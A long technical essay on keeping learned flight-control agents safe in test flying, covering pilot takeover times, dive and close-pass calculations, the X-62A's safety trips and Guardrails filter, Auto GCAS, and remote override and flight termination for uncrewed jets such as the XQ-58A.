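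The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how serious that mistake can be. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately with the trim switches on the control column. In the simulator tests of that assumption, according to Aerospace America, pilots did not get the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, or some of the other alerts that the accident crews faced. The tests presented the unwanted movement without the failure that had caused it.

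The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions about recognition and response, which were based on FAA guidance. It criticised that guidance for giving no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once, and called for a standard way to check such assumptions. In 2023, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association made pilot response time one of twelve main topics for its recommendations (GAMA, 2023).

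MCAS was conventional software, but a learned controller can create a similar situation. If a faulty airspeed sensor misleads an agent, the pilot may face a strange manoeuvre, a false speed reading and a warning tone together. A useful simulator test would include all three, at a moment the pilot could not predict. The 59 runs with hidden faults, suggested earlier to test whether pilots notice a problem, could also be used to measure response times. If the runs are independent and representative, then with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of responses will take no longer than the slowest of the 59.

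### A dive

A worked example shows how a delay uses up height. Suppose that an agent has put a fighter into a dive, with its flight path 30 degrees below the horizon and a speed of 700 feet a second, or about 480 miles an hour. The aircraft loses

700 × sin 30° = 350 feet

of height every second. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to take over, that costs 1,050 feet.

The pilot then pulls out. Assume a constant net acceleration of 4 g across the flight path, or about 129 feet per second squared. The aircraft follows part of a circle with radius

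r = 700² / 129 ≈ 3,800 feet

and the height it loses before it is level is

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 510 feet

The aircraft loses about 1,560 feet in total, two-thirds of it before the pilot has done anything. The pull-out lasts about 2.8 seconds, almost as long as the delay, but the aircraft loses half as much altitude in it because the dive becomes shallower as soon as the pull-out starts. Pulling 6 g instead of 4 would cut the altitude lost in the pull-out by 170 feet, to about 340 feet. Taking over half a second sooner would reduce the total by the same amount, without the extra strain on the pilot's body.

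The calculation assumes that the wings are level, that the full 4 g is available at once, and that the speed stays constant, although a diving aircraft may accelerate. Gravity pulls against the recovery, so for a net 4 g the crew would feel nearly 5 g. If the load built up with the half-second lag used earlier for the X-62A, the aircraft would lose roughly another 160 feet. If it were upside down and took 2 seconds to roll upright, it would lose about 700 feet more at the original rate of descent.

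The most important simplification is that the dive gets no steeper during the delay. Suppose the agent keeps pushing the nose down, with a net acceleration of 1 g perpendicular to the flight path, so that the crew are almost weightless. After 3 seconds the flight path is about 38 degrees below horizontal. The aircraft has lost 1,170 feet instead of 1,050, and the pull-out takes 800 feet instead of 510. The total rises to almost 2,000 feet, mostly because the pilot has to recover from a steeper dive.

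### A close pass

In their 2023 dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 flew towards each other nose to nose. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that they came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If 1,200 miles an hour was the speed at which the gap closed, that is 1,760 feet a second, and 2,000 feet would last

2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

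provided the two paths met.

The published accounts do not confirm that 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed. The Aviationist does not say whose speed it was, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes the aircraft as coming within 2,000 feet while "flying at Mach 2", which would be more than 1,300 miles an hour. A closing speed is more likely, because fighters usually turn and fight at about 600 miles an hour or slower, and two meeting head-on at 600 would close at 1,200. If each had been flying at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have closed the 2,000 feet head-on in less than 0.6 seconds.

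A takeover that begins at 2,000 feet on a collision course is too late. The regulators' 2-second allowance for manoeuvring flight is longer than the time to impact, and the fastest first response to the violent roll in Beringer and Harris's study took 1.09 seconds. The pilot would then have no time left to move the aircraft.

Suppose the pilot needs 2 seconds to take over and must then shift the aircraft 100 feet sideways. With a net 4 g in that direction, the shift takes about 1.2 seconds, so the failure would have to begin about 3.2 seconds before the two aircraft meet, when they are about 5,700 feet apart. If the takeover takes 4 seconds, that distance rises to about 9,200 feet. Both figures ignore the time to roll and assume that the other pilot does nothing, though in practice both pilots might try to get out of the way.

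In the real dogfights, the aircraft may not have been on a collision course. If the plan was for them to pass 2,000 feet apart, the safety pilot would have needed to intervene only if the agent had turned towards its opponent. Such flying is still dangerous, and Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, pointed to dozens of midair collisions in the F-16 and F/A-18 communities over recent decades. The X-62A's pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, so those flights do not show whether it would have helped when the aircraft were closest.

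### Which failures leave time for a human

Human override works best against slow failures at a safe height. An aircraft that drifts down at 10 feet a second from 3,000 feet above its minimum altitude takes 5 minutes to reach it. Even the pilot who needed 263 seconds to recognise the drifting attitude indicator would have had about half a minute left. A wrong turn at altitude is also usually recoverable. At 700 feet a second, an agent that turns towards a range boundary 5 miles away reaches it in about 38 seconds. That leaves time to take over even if the pilot is unsure for several seconds.

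The extra time helps only if something draws the pilot's attention to the failure. For a slow drift, a written abort limit and regular calls of altitude or position therefore help more than a faster switch.

A sudden full control deflection is different, particularly when the margin is structural load. If an agent holding a 4 g turn abruptly commanded the maximum, and the load rose by 6 g a second, it would pass 9 g in less than a second. Starting at 30,000 feet instead of 10,000 would not help, because height does not protect the wings from overload. Only something that limits or stops the command within a fraction of a second can prevent the overload.

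Close formation has the same problem with distance. Suppose that a controller suddenly accelerates an aircraft sideways towards its neighbour at a, and the pilot takes over after a time T and accelerates it equally hard the other way. During the takeover, the aircraft moves ½aT². It then covers the same distance again before it stops closing, so the gap has to be at least

d = aT²

With a sideways acceleration of 1 g, a pilot 100 feet from the other aircraft has to take over within about 1.8 seconds, and one 50 feet away within about 1.2. The regulators' 2 seconds would require almost 130 feet of separation, and their 4 seconds about 515 feet. The formula ignores the time the aircraft needs to roll in each direction. The roll at the start gives the pilot a little longer, but the roll back takes up some of that extra time.

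Under the Have Leash speed limit of 10 feet a second, an aircraft drifting steadily from 100 feet away would take more than 10 seconds to close the gap, which is enough time for an attentive pilot to take over. But a hardover at 100 feet could cause a collision within about 2.5 seconds if the pilot did nothing. The speed limit therefore gives little protection against a sudden turn, for which the team needs either more distance or automation.

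### Buying time with height and distance

A minimum altitude gives the pilot time to take over only if it is high enough for the steepest dive the test allows. The figures below use the earlier example of 700 feet a second, a 3-second takeover and a pull-out at a net 4 g.

| Dive angle | Height lost in takeover | Height lost in pull-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 1,050 ft | 510 ft | 1,560 ft |
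| 45 degrees | 1,480 ft | 1,110 ft | 2,600 ft |
| 60 degrees | 1,820 ft | 1,900 ft | 3,720 ft |

If takeover time is measured from when the aircraft reaches the abort limit, that limit must be at least this far above the ground. An altitude that is safe for a 30-degree dive would be more than 2,000 feet too low for a 60-degree one. A team can set the altitude for the steepest case, or add a limit on dive angle or descent rate so that a steep dive ends the test point sooner. The second choice leaves more airspace usable but gives the pilot another value to watch.

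Airliner certification offers a precedent for adding a buffer. Some autopilots do not protect the aircraft against the effects of their own failures. On approaches without vertical guidance, the FAA typically sets the minimum height for using such an autopilot at 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the identified failure, whichever is greater. Doubling the loss in the 30-degree example would give 3,120 feet, enough for a takeover of about 7.5 seconds. That is still less than the median for the moderate roll in Beringer and Harris's study.

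Extra height also has drawbacks. Thinner air changes how the aircraft flies, and flying only at height doesn't show how the agent behaves near the real ground. A team can partly address this by giving the agent an artificial ground several thousand feet up. If the agent flew below it, that would be a serious failure, but the safety pilot would still have height to recover.

Separation works similarly, except that for a sudden sideways turn, the time available grows only with the square root of the distance. By the same formula, a net 6 g turn towards an opponent 2,000 feet to the side gives the pilot about 3.2 seconds to take over, while 500 feet gives 1.6. Planners gain more by first removing the other aircraft, as they did in December 2022, when the dogfighting agents on the X-62A flew against simulated opponents. The later flights against a real F-16 began with defensive manoeuvres before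 moving on to nose-to-nose attacks.

Distance rules also have to apply to the agent. In DARPA's simulated dogfights of 2020, the winning agent took aggressive head-on gun shots as the aircraft first met, which gave it an advantage over a human opponent who kept to the safety limits in Air Force instructions. The early simulations for the X-62A had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the programme added them before any agent flew. A separation rule likewise has to be part of the agent's training or of software that can enforce it, because the safety pilot cannot act in time in a head-on pass at 2,000 feet.

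## Automatic disengagement and safety filters

An agent that commands a full control deflection, or turns into another aircraft at close range, can do harm before a pilot can react. Test teams guard against such fast failures with run-time assurance, a term for any independent system that monitors a controller in operation and intervenes to keep the aircraft safe. Some of these systems disconnect the agent, while others only correct its commands. They apply their limits equally strictly on every flight, but they enforce only the limits that people have specified.

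### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A received major hardware and software upgrades in 2022 so that it could carry learned agents, but the Air Force did not change its safety trips. According to The Air Current, the trips cover more than 200 limits and were first proven in the late 1990s.

Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what such a system may monitor on the X-62A or on Calspan's Learjet, whose limits differ:

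- the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they move
- the angles at which the air meets the aircraft from below (angle of attack) and from the side (sideslip)
- the vertical and sideways load factors
- airspeed
- roll angle, roll rate and yaw
- structural limits on the control surfaces.

These values describe the aircraft, not how the controller chose its commands. A limit on angle of attack therefore works as well for a neural network as for a conventional autopilot, which is probably why the Air Force could keep a system more than twenty years older than the agents.

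The limits are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, so after an automatic disengagement the safety pilot should take over an aircraft that is still flying in a way an F-16 can sustain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip disengages the agent at 6 g, the airframe tolerates 9 g, and a faulty agent raises the load by 6 g a second. The load would go from 6 g to 9 g in half a second. A monitor that checks 50 times a second would detect the breach within 0.02 seconds, which leaves at least 0.48 seconds to stop the load from rising. Setting the trip at 9 g would give the agent more freedom, but the monitor would then act only when the airframe was already at its limit.

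The restricted envelope prevents the agent from using everything an F-16 can do, but training can teach it to stay clear of the envelope's edges. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a simulated training episode whenever the agent would have caused a trip, so that it can't earn any more reward in that episode. This works only to the extent that the simulated aircraft trips in the same conditions as the real one.

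### The claim of low risk

Bill Gray, the X-62A safety pilot and chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test flown this way had been "low risk". He said that in flight testing this means a risk "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". He gave the unchanged safety trips as a main reason the risk was low, even though the team was handing the aircraft to what he called "completely unproven robots".

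His argument is convincing for loss of control and structural overload, because the trips measure the values that lead to these failures. An agent that pulls too hard reaches a limit that has protected the aircraft in other experiments for more than two decades.

The case for automatic disengagement is less convincing for collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor checks only the state of its own aircraft, and two aircraft can hit each other while all those values are normal. In the 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16, protection from collision had to come from separation rules, gradual build-up, the safety algorithms written for the agents, and the pilots. Those measures may well have been enough, but the automatic trips are not evidence that they were.

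The comparison with normal flying also sets a modest standard. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), says that the Air Force has lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. Practice dogfights are part of normal F-16 flying, so a dogfight against an agent could meet Gray's definition and still involve a real danger of collision.

A short programme also cannot do much to confirm a risk rating. A hundred test points without an accident would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 100, and no test team would accept a rate that high.

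### Trips, switches and filters

A safety trip ends the test point. Other kinds of run-time assurance let it continue:

| Kind | What it does near a limit | Who or what flies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | Disconnects the controller under test | The safety pilot, until the crew re-engage the controller |
| Switch to a backup manoeuvre | Replaces the controller's commands with a prepared manoeuvre | The controller again, once the danger has passed |
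| Safety filter | Changes the unsafe part of a command | The controller, within the limits |

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish latched systems, which keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition, from unlatched ones, which can pass control back and forth repeatedly. A filter is unlatched, while a trip is effectively latched because the agent stays off until somebody turns it on again.

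A trip is the easiest of the three to check, since it needs only a measurement, a limit and a pilot. But Singletary and colleagues argue that trips can be too restrictive for an aircraft that must manoeuvre hard near its limits. For example, an agent learning to fly along the edge of a test range might trigger trips so often that the team would get no useful data.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a popular rule can trigger a backup manoeuvre too late. The rule predicts the aircraft's path under the untrusted controller over the next few moments and switches to the backup only if that path breaks a limit. By then, inertia and delay may prevent the backup from avoiding the violation.

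In the earlier dive at 700 feet a second, the aircraft was losing 350 feet of height a second and needed about 510 feet to pull out. A rule based on the predicted altitude one second ahead would switch to the backup 350 feet above the minimum altitude, so the aircraft would drop about 160 feet below the minimum even if the backup flew perfectly.

The solution is to switch to the backup manoeuvre while it can still succeed, which here means at 510 feet or higher. Miller and colleagues point out that this rule is safe but sometimes interrupts a controller that is flying safely. For example, a controller about to pull out at a net 6 g would need only about 340 feet, but a rule based on a 4 g backup would interrupt it at 510 feet.

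To reduce such interruptions, they trained the switching rule itself by reinforcement learning. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller flew considerably more of the time than under existing rules. In a flight test, however, the safeguard against a learned controller would itself be learned. Their safety proof applies to a model of the aircraft, so engineers would still have to show that the model was good enough.

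### How a safety filter works

Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, needs a safety limit, a backup manoeuvre and a way to mix two sets of commands.

The limit takes the form of a function h of the aircraft's state, which is zero or more when the aircraft respects the limit. For a minimum altitude it is simply

h = altitude − minimum altitude

With several limits, the filter uses whichever value of h is smallest.

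A positive h is not enough for safety, because an aircraft may be above its minimum altitude and diving too steeply to stay there. The filter therefore calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. For the X-62A, the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. This takes the aircraft away from the edge of the range without sending it towards the floor or the ceiling. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ,

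load factor = 1 / cos φ

turn radius = V² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 700 feet a second, a 60-degree bank gives a load of 2 g and a radius of about 8,800 feet. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary covers one radius towards it before it is flying parallel, so it has to start turning at least that far away, with some extra distance for the roll.

The filter follows the imagined backup manoeuvre for a fixed time and calculates

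h_I = min(lowest h on the way, h_b at the end)

The second value, h_b, is zero or more if the manoeuvre has brought the aircraft to a state where it can stay safe, such as a completed turn. The safe set consists of all states in which h_I is zero or more. An aircraft in the safe set could start the backup manoeuvre at once and finish it without breaking a limit.

Finally, the filter mixes the pilot's or agent's command with the one from the backup manoeuvre:

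command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

The blending value λ ranges from almost 0 well inside the safe set, where the desired command passes through nearly unchanged, to 1 at the edge, where the filter uses only the backup command. Engineers choose β, which sets how close to the edge the aircraft must be before the filter has a noticeable effect.

Say that β is 0.01 per foot, that a pilot near the minimum altitude keeps pushing for 0 g, and that the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g. Again the numbers are invented:

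| Margin h_I | λ | Load factor commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | 0.05 | 0.07 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 0.55 g |
| 40 ft | 0.67 | 1.0 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.5 g |

The margin in the first column is the height that would be left after the backup manoeuvre, so the aircraft itself may be much higher. In nearly level flight, a command below 1 g curves the flight path downwards and one above 1 g curves it upwards. With about 40 feet of margin left, the filter stops the pilot from steepening the descent. As the margin shrinks further, it begins to raise the nose even though the pilot is still pushing it down.

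Hobbs and colleagues describe another design, which searches for the safe command closest to the desired one. It minimises

‖desired command − command‖²

while requiring that

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that is zero at the limit and grows with distance from it. If α(h) were 0.1h, an aircraft with a margin of 1,000 feet could lose up to 100 feet of it a second, but one with 100 feet could lose only 10. This design changes the command no more than it has to. Blending is less precise, because λ depends on where the aircraft is and not on what the pilot is asking for, so near the edge it also alters harmless commands. Singletary and colleagues chose it because the usual search needs gradients of the safety function, which are hard to compute for a model as complicated as an aircraft's.

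### The Guardrails flights of September 2024

Before the X-62A flights, Singletary and colleagues tested a version of their filter on quadrotor drones, including one that stopped short of a virtual wall from more than 100 kilometres an hour. The X-62A flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The aircraft can carry an agent, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and tried to breach the limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes.

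In the load test, the permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g. The filter needed no backup manoeuvre because it could cap the command at 4 g. The small overshoots mentioned earlier occurred because the aircraft does not follow commands as closely as it does in the model. A slightly lower cap would have allowed for this.

In the altitude test, the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet, between a floor of 18,700 and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

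The aircraft bobbed gently up and down near the limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. As it neared the floor, λ rose and the backup command lifted the aircraft away. As the aircraft climbed, λ fell again, and the pilot's push brought it back down. A different choice of λ would have damped this motion, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

To test a boundary of the airspace, the pilot flew straight at it. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ strongly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about another 25 seconds to roll into the forbidden area, but λ was close to 1 and the pilot's inputs had almost no effect.

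The hardest tests combined the boundary, the altitude floor and the load limit. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area. A level turn at that angle needs 3.9 g, so the aircraft could hardly have turned any tighter without losing height or exceeding 4 g. The pilot turned away, got full control back, and flew at the boundary again from the other side with the nose down. On reaching the floor, the pilot pulled up hard, and the filter allowed the pull but capped it at 4 g. Another test repeated such runs for ten minutes.

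These are good results for a first test on a full-sized jet, but 14 successes out of 14 show only that the success rate is above about 81 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes the test points were independent, and it is slightly conservative because several of them contained more than one attack. An independent repetition would be valuable because Andrew Singletary, the first author, is chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into products.

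It is uncertain how far the results apply to agents. In one way the human pilot was a harder test for the filter, because the pilot was trying to break the limits and an agent normally would not be. But a person moves the stick fairly smoothly and can feel when the filter intervenes, while an agent may change its commands many times a second. If the agent trained without the filter, the aircraft will suddenly stop responding as it did in training when the filter intervenes, and the agent may react with larger and larger commands.

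The theory covers any source of commands, provided the commands do not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A neural network can satisfy this condition and still change its commands by a large amount in response to a small change in state. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test their filter with both a scripted controller and a network. The scripted controller seems a sensible step between a human and a network because the team can repeat exactly the same attack.

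### Safety rules alongside an agent

The safety rules that the X-62A carried in April 2026 were part of a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler reports that the Test Pilot School installed an outside company's agent for the same programme and finished the ground tests for this and a parallel programme within three months.

The announcement lists the rules and the agent as separate new technologies. It does not explain how the rules worked or which limits they enforced, and it gives no results. The rules may have corrected the agent in flight, or the team may have tested them separately. HAVE HOLIDAYS therefore shows that the Air Force is still developing this kind of protection, but not yet that a filter can restrain an agent.

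In the parallel programme, HAVE HEAT, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target and intercept it. When an agent's task is to get close to another aircraft, a minimum distance conflicts with that task, so enforcing the distance outside the agent is safer than relying on training alone.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that automatic systems can rescue an aircraft without the pilot's help comes from routine flying with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Auto GCAS is conventional software that protects aircraft flown by humans.

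Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then switches to a backup manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The switch is automatic, but the pilot can override it.

In one case, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. The pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. A safety system that relied on the pilot to notice the danger, decide what to do or take control before then would have failed.

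AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts come from developers of the system. Neither is dated, so they may differ because they were made at different times. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

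Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This judgement is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. A distracted pilot might have looked up a second later, but the system waits so long to act that recovery could by then have required a much harder pull. This late trigger makes the count of saves more credible than it would be for a system that stepped in early.

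Auto GCAS also went through far more testing than any published filter for learned controllers. Air Combat Command reports that by the autumn of 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of service flying, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. The system entered service about four years later.

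*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes into the ground. AFRL believes that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Together the two figures imply that the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, although the 98 per cent figure comes from AFRL, which helped to develop it.

Without an automatic pull-up system, even experienced test pilots can fly into the ground. Major Aaron George, an Air Force test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died this way in their jet in 2001. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a later commander of George's squadron as saying that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

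In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared from radar over the sea after its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, reported a software anomaly and showed signs of spatial disorientation. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that Taiwan had 139 F-16Vs without an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). It also cites a Taiwanese general as saying that the US Air Force had not yet fitted the system to all its F-16s either. The US Navy is only now preparing to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

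Preventing collisions between aircraft is harder than preventing collisions with the ground, because a map can't show where another aircraft is. AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a data link to share their position, speed and altitude quickly and securely. The link AFRL used was good enough for tests, so a team planning a dogfight between an agent and a crewed aircraft could perhaps fit both with one long before the whole fleet had it. Guardrails did not protect against collisions with other aircraft in its 2024 flights, and Singletary and colleagues list adding that protection as future work.

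### What automatic protection can miss

The accuracy of a filter's predictions depends on its model of the aircraft. Guardrails treated the X-62A as a single point, assumed that its angle of attack was zero, and left out the wind. At 700 feet a second and a 60-degree bank, a quarter-turn away from a boundary takes about 20 seconds. In that time, a wind of 50 feet a second towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 1,000 feet closer. The filter repeats its prediction from the measured position, so it would respond to the drift, but it would start the turn too late to keep its full margin. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for wind. Singletary and colleagues cite robots and drones that stayed within their limits even though their filters used much simpler models. Those results are encouraging, but they do not measure the error on a fighter.

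A safety filter with a perfect model can still fail if its sensors are faulty. If the measured altitude is 500 feet too high, the filter will let the aircraft fly 500 feet below its minimum. Hobbs and colleagues want each aircraft in their formation test to check whether values are reasonable before using them. Such a check would catch an altitude reading that jumped from 20,000 feet to zero, but probably not one that drifted by a few feet a second. To prevent a collision with another aircraft, the filter also needs that aircraft's position, which may be out of date if the data link is lost.

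Safety filters can lack limits for some dangers. In some of the Guardrails tests, for example, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no limit to prevent it. The filter's own manoeuvres may have contributed, because hard turns at constant height slow an aircraft unless it has enough thrust. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack. Hobbs and colleagues list airspeed among the values for the safety trips, so the trips could have stopped the loss of speed before it became dangerous. This is a good reason to use both systems, as long as the same people have not overlooked the same danger in both.

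More limits also mean more false trips. If each of 200 limits independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of tripping falsely during a test point, about 2 per cent of test points would end needlessly. On a flight with 17 test points, the chance of at least one false trip would be about 29 per cent. Crews who see many false trips may press for looser limits or take real trips less seriously. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance how many false alarms and missed dangers they can accept, since reducing one often increases the other.

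Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues regard as too cautious. Auto GCAS, by contrast, acts only at the last moment to avoid disturbing pilots during demanding low-level training, but this leaves little height if the recovery goes wrong.

Limits can also conflict. Auto GCAS pulls 5 g to avoid the ground, while the filter on the X-62A capped every pull at 4 g, including the pilot's pull away from the floor. The floor was thousands of feet up, so the aircraft didn't need the extra 1 g. Near real terrain, a filter that started its recovery slightly late could hold the aircraft to 4 g until it hit the ground. Designers therefore have to decide which limit the aircraft may break to avoid a worse outcome.

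A safety trip can create a similar problem when it hands over to the pilot. For example, an agent might turn hard to avoid an oncoming aircraft and exceed a load limit. The trip disconnects the agent and ends the turn, which prevents an overload but may make a collision more likely, because the pilot receives a stable aircraft flying towards the other one. Even with no other aircraft nearby, the pilot may get control when the aircraft is slow, low or still descending, without knowing which of 200 limits caused the trip.

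After an automatic disengagement, the pilot has to recognise what is wrong and decide on a recovery. A spoken message such as "airspeed" or "load" at that moment could help the pilot do both faster. The team can also keep the agent from starting a manoeuvre unless the aircraft has enough height and distance to recover from a disengagement at the manoeuvre's worst point.

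## Overriding from the ground when nobody is on board

When a safety trip disconnects the agent on an uncrewed aircraft, either a remote pilot takes over by radio or the aircraft's own autopilot does. A crash cannot hurt the remote pilot, but he or she has less information about what the aircraft is doing than a pilot on board would, and gets it later.

A safety pilot on board feels a sudden roll or pull before reading any instrument. A remote pilot feels no motion and relies on figures on a screen, sometimes with a camera picture that covers much less than the view through a canopy. Beringer and Harris's simulator pilots also felt no motion, so their times, such as the median of 8.5 seconds to disconnect the autopilot after a moderate roll failure, may be better estimates for remote pilots than for safety pilots in a real jet.

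The radio link adds a delay in each direction:

takeover time = delay down + recognition + decision + movement + delay up + transfer

A geostationary satellite orbits about 22,000 miles up, so a signal sent through one takes roughly a quarter of a second to get from the aircraft to the pilot, and a command takes as long to get back. The aircraft in the earlier dive was losing 350 feet of height a second, so it would fall about 175 feet in that half-second. Over a direct radio link of 100 miles, the signal takes about half a thousandth of a second, and nearly all of the delay comes from the equipment at each end.

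Half a second is small compared with 8.5, so slow recognition will usually matter more than the link. The delay becomes more troublesome once the pilot starts to fly by hand. Suppose that the nose swings up and down once a second and the pilot corrects each swing as it appears on the screen. With a total delay of half a second, each correction takes effect when the nose is already swinging the other way, and makes the motion worse. As a fraction of the cycle,

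lag = 360° × delay / period

which is 180 degrees here. If one swing takes ten seconds, the same delay gives a lag of only 18 degrees, which is much easier to handle. This is a good reason to leave quick corrections to an autopilot and have the remote pilot command a heading or an altitude instead.

A remote operator can also have good information that differs from what the software uses. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe a hypothetical landing by the X-47B, an uncrewed naval jet. The software has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip higher up. The estimate is too high for a landing, and the software aborts. The operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land. With fuel running low, the operator should force the landing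 at once, but may instead request another attempt, which the software will also abort.

When the override is on the ground, a warning often has to pass through more people before anyone acts on it. If a chase pilot sees the test aircraft turn the wrong way and takes 2 seconds to say so, and a test conductor takes another 2 to pass it on, 4 seconds pass before the remote pilot can start deciding what to do. The chase pilot should be able to speak to the remote pilot directly.

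Overriding from the ground also has some advantages. A hard pull by the agent cannot make the remote pilot sick or unconscious. Several people can watch the same data on large screens, and a tired pilot can hand over to a fresh one during a long flight.

### When the link fails

If the link fails completely, the remote pilot can do nothing. The aircraft usually detects the failure when a regular signal from the ground stops arriving, and engineers must choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost. If the wait is short, brief interruptions can abort the test. During a ten-second wait, an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second travels 7,000 feet, and if the agent is still in control, nobody can override it. One solution is to disconnect the agent almost immediately, let the autopilot hold the aircraft steady, and wait longer before treating the link as lost.

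The aircraft then follows its lost-link behaviour, a plan the team loaded beforehand. It may climb, which often improves reception, and circle at a chosen point while the operators try to reconnect. If they fail, it may fly home and land itself, or go to an empty area and come down there. None of this should depend on the agent, since the agent may have malfunctioned. The plan also has to stay up to date, because a route that was clear at take-off may later cross another aircraft's airspace.

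A remote pilot cannot tell from a blank screen whether the radio or the aircraft has failed. Other people nearby, such as a chase pilot or a radar operator, may be the only ones who can.

As a last resort, someone on the ground can send a flight termination command, which ends the flight, for example by stopping the engine, driving the control surfaces to positions that make the aircraft tumble, or releasing a parachute. The receiver should have its own radio and power supply so that a fault in the normal link does not disable it too. On test ranges, a safety officer from outside the test team commonly makes the decision while tracking the aircraft's position against lines on a map.

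Those lines have to be well inside the edge of the range. Without air resistance, an aircraft falling from 20,000 feet takes about 35 seconds to reach the ground, and at 700 feet a second it would travel almost 25,000 feet in that time. If the officer needs 5 seconds to act, the total is about 28,000 feet, or more than 5 miles. Air resistance shortens that distance considerably. A parachute makes the impact gentler, but the aircraft drifts with the wind for longer. At a descent rate of 20 feet a second, it would be in the air for nearly 17 minutes, and a wind of 20 feet a second would carry it almost 4 miles.

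Termination sacrifices the aircraft to protect the people below, so the officer needs more evidence than a safety pilot who only switches off an agent. Under the earlier rule, the safety pilot could act on almost any real doubt, because doing so would lose only a test point. If losing the aircraft is, say, a tenth as bad as the harm on the ground, the officer should wait until the chance of that harm is above 1 in 10. Waiting for more evidence takes time, which is another reason to draw the lines well inside the range.

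### The XQ-58A flights of July 2023

Bowers, of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give an unusually open account of how a team prepared to override agents from the ground when they flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. They call the July 2023 test the first in which machine-learning agents flew an aircraft in Group 5, the heaviest US class of uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a three-hour sortie on 25 July over the test ranges at Eglin in Florida, in which an agent solved a tactical "challenge problem".

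The laboratory had trained the agents by deep reinforcement learning. The agents commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle, as agents do on the X-62A. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* reports that the same algorithms had flown the X-62A in December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they were refined over millions of hours of simulation, ten sorties on the X-62A, and ground tests with the XQ-58A's hardware. Moving to the XQ-58A was still a considerable change, because separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents.

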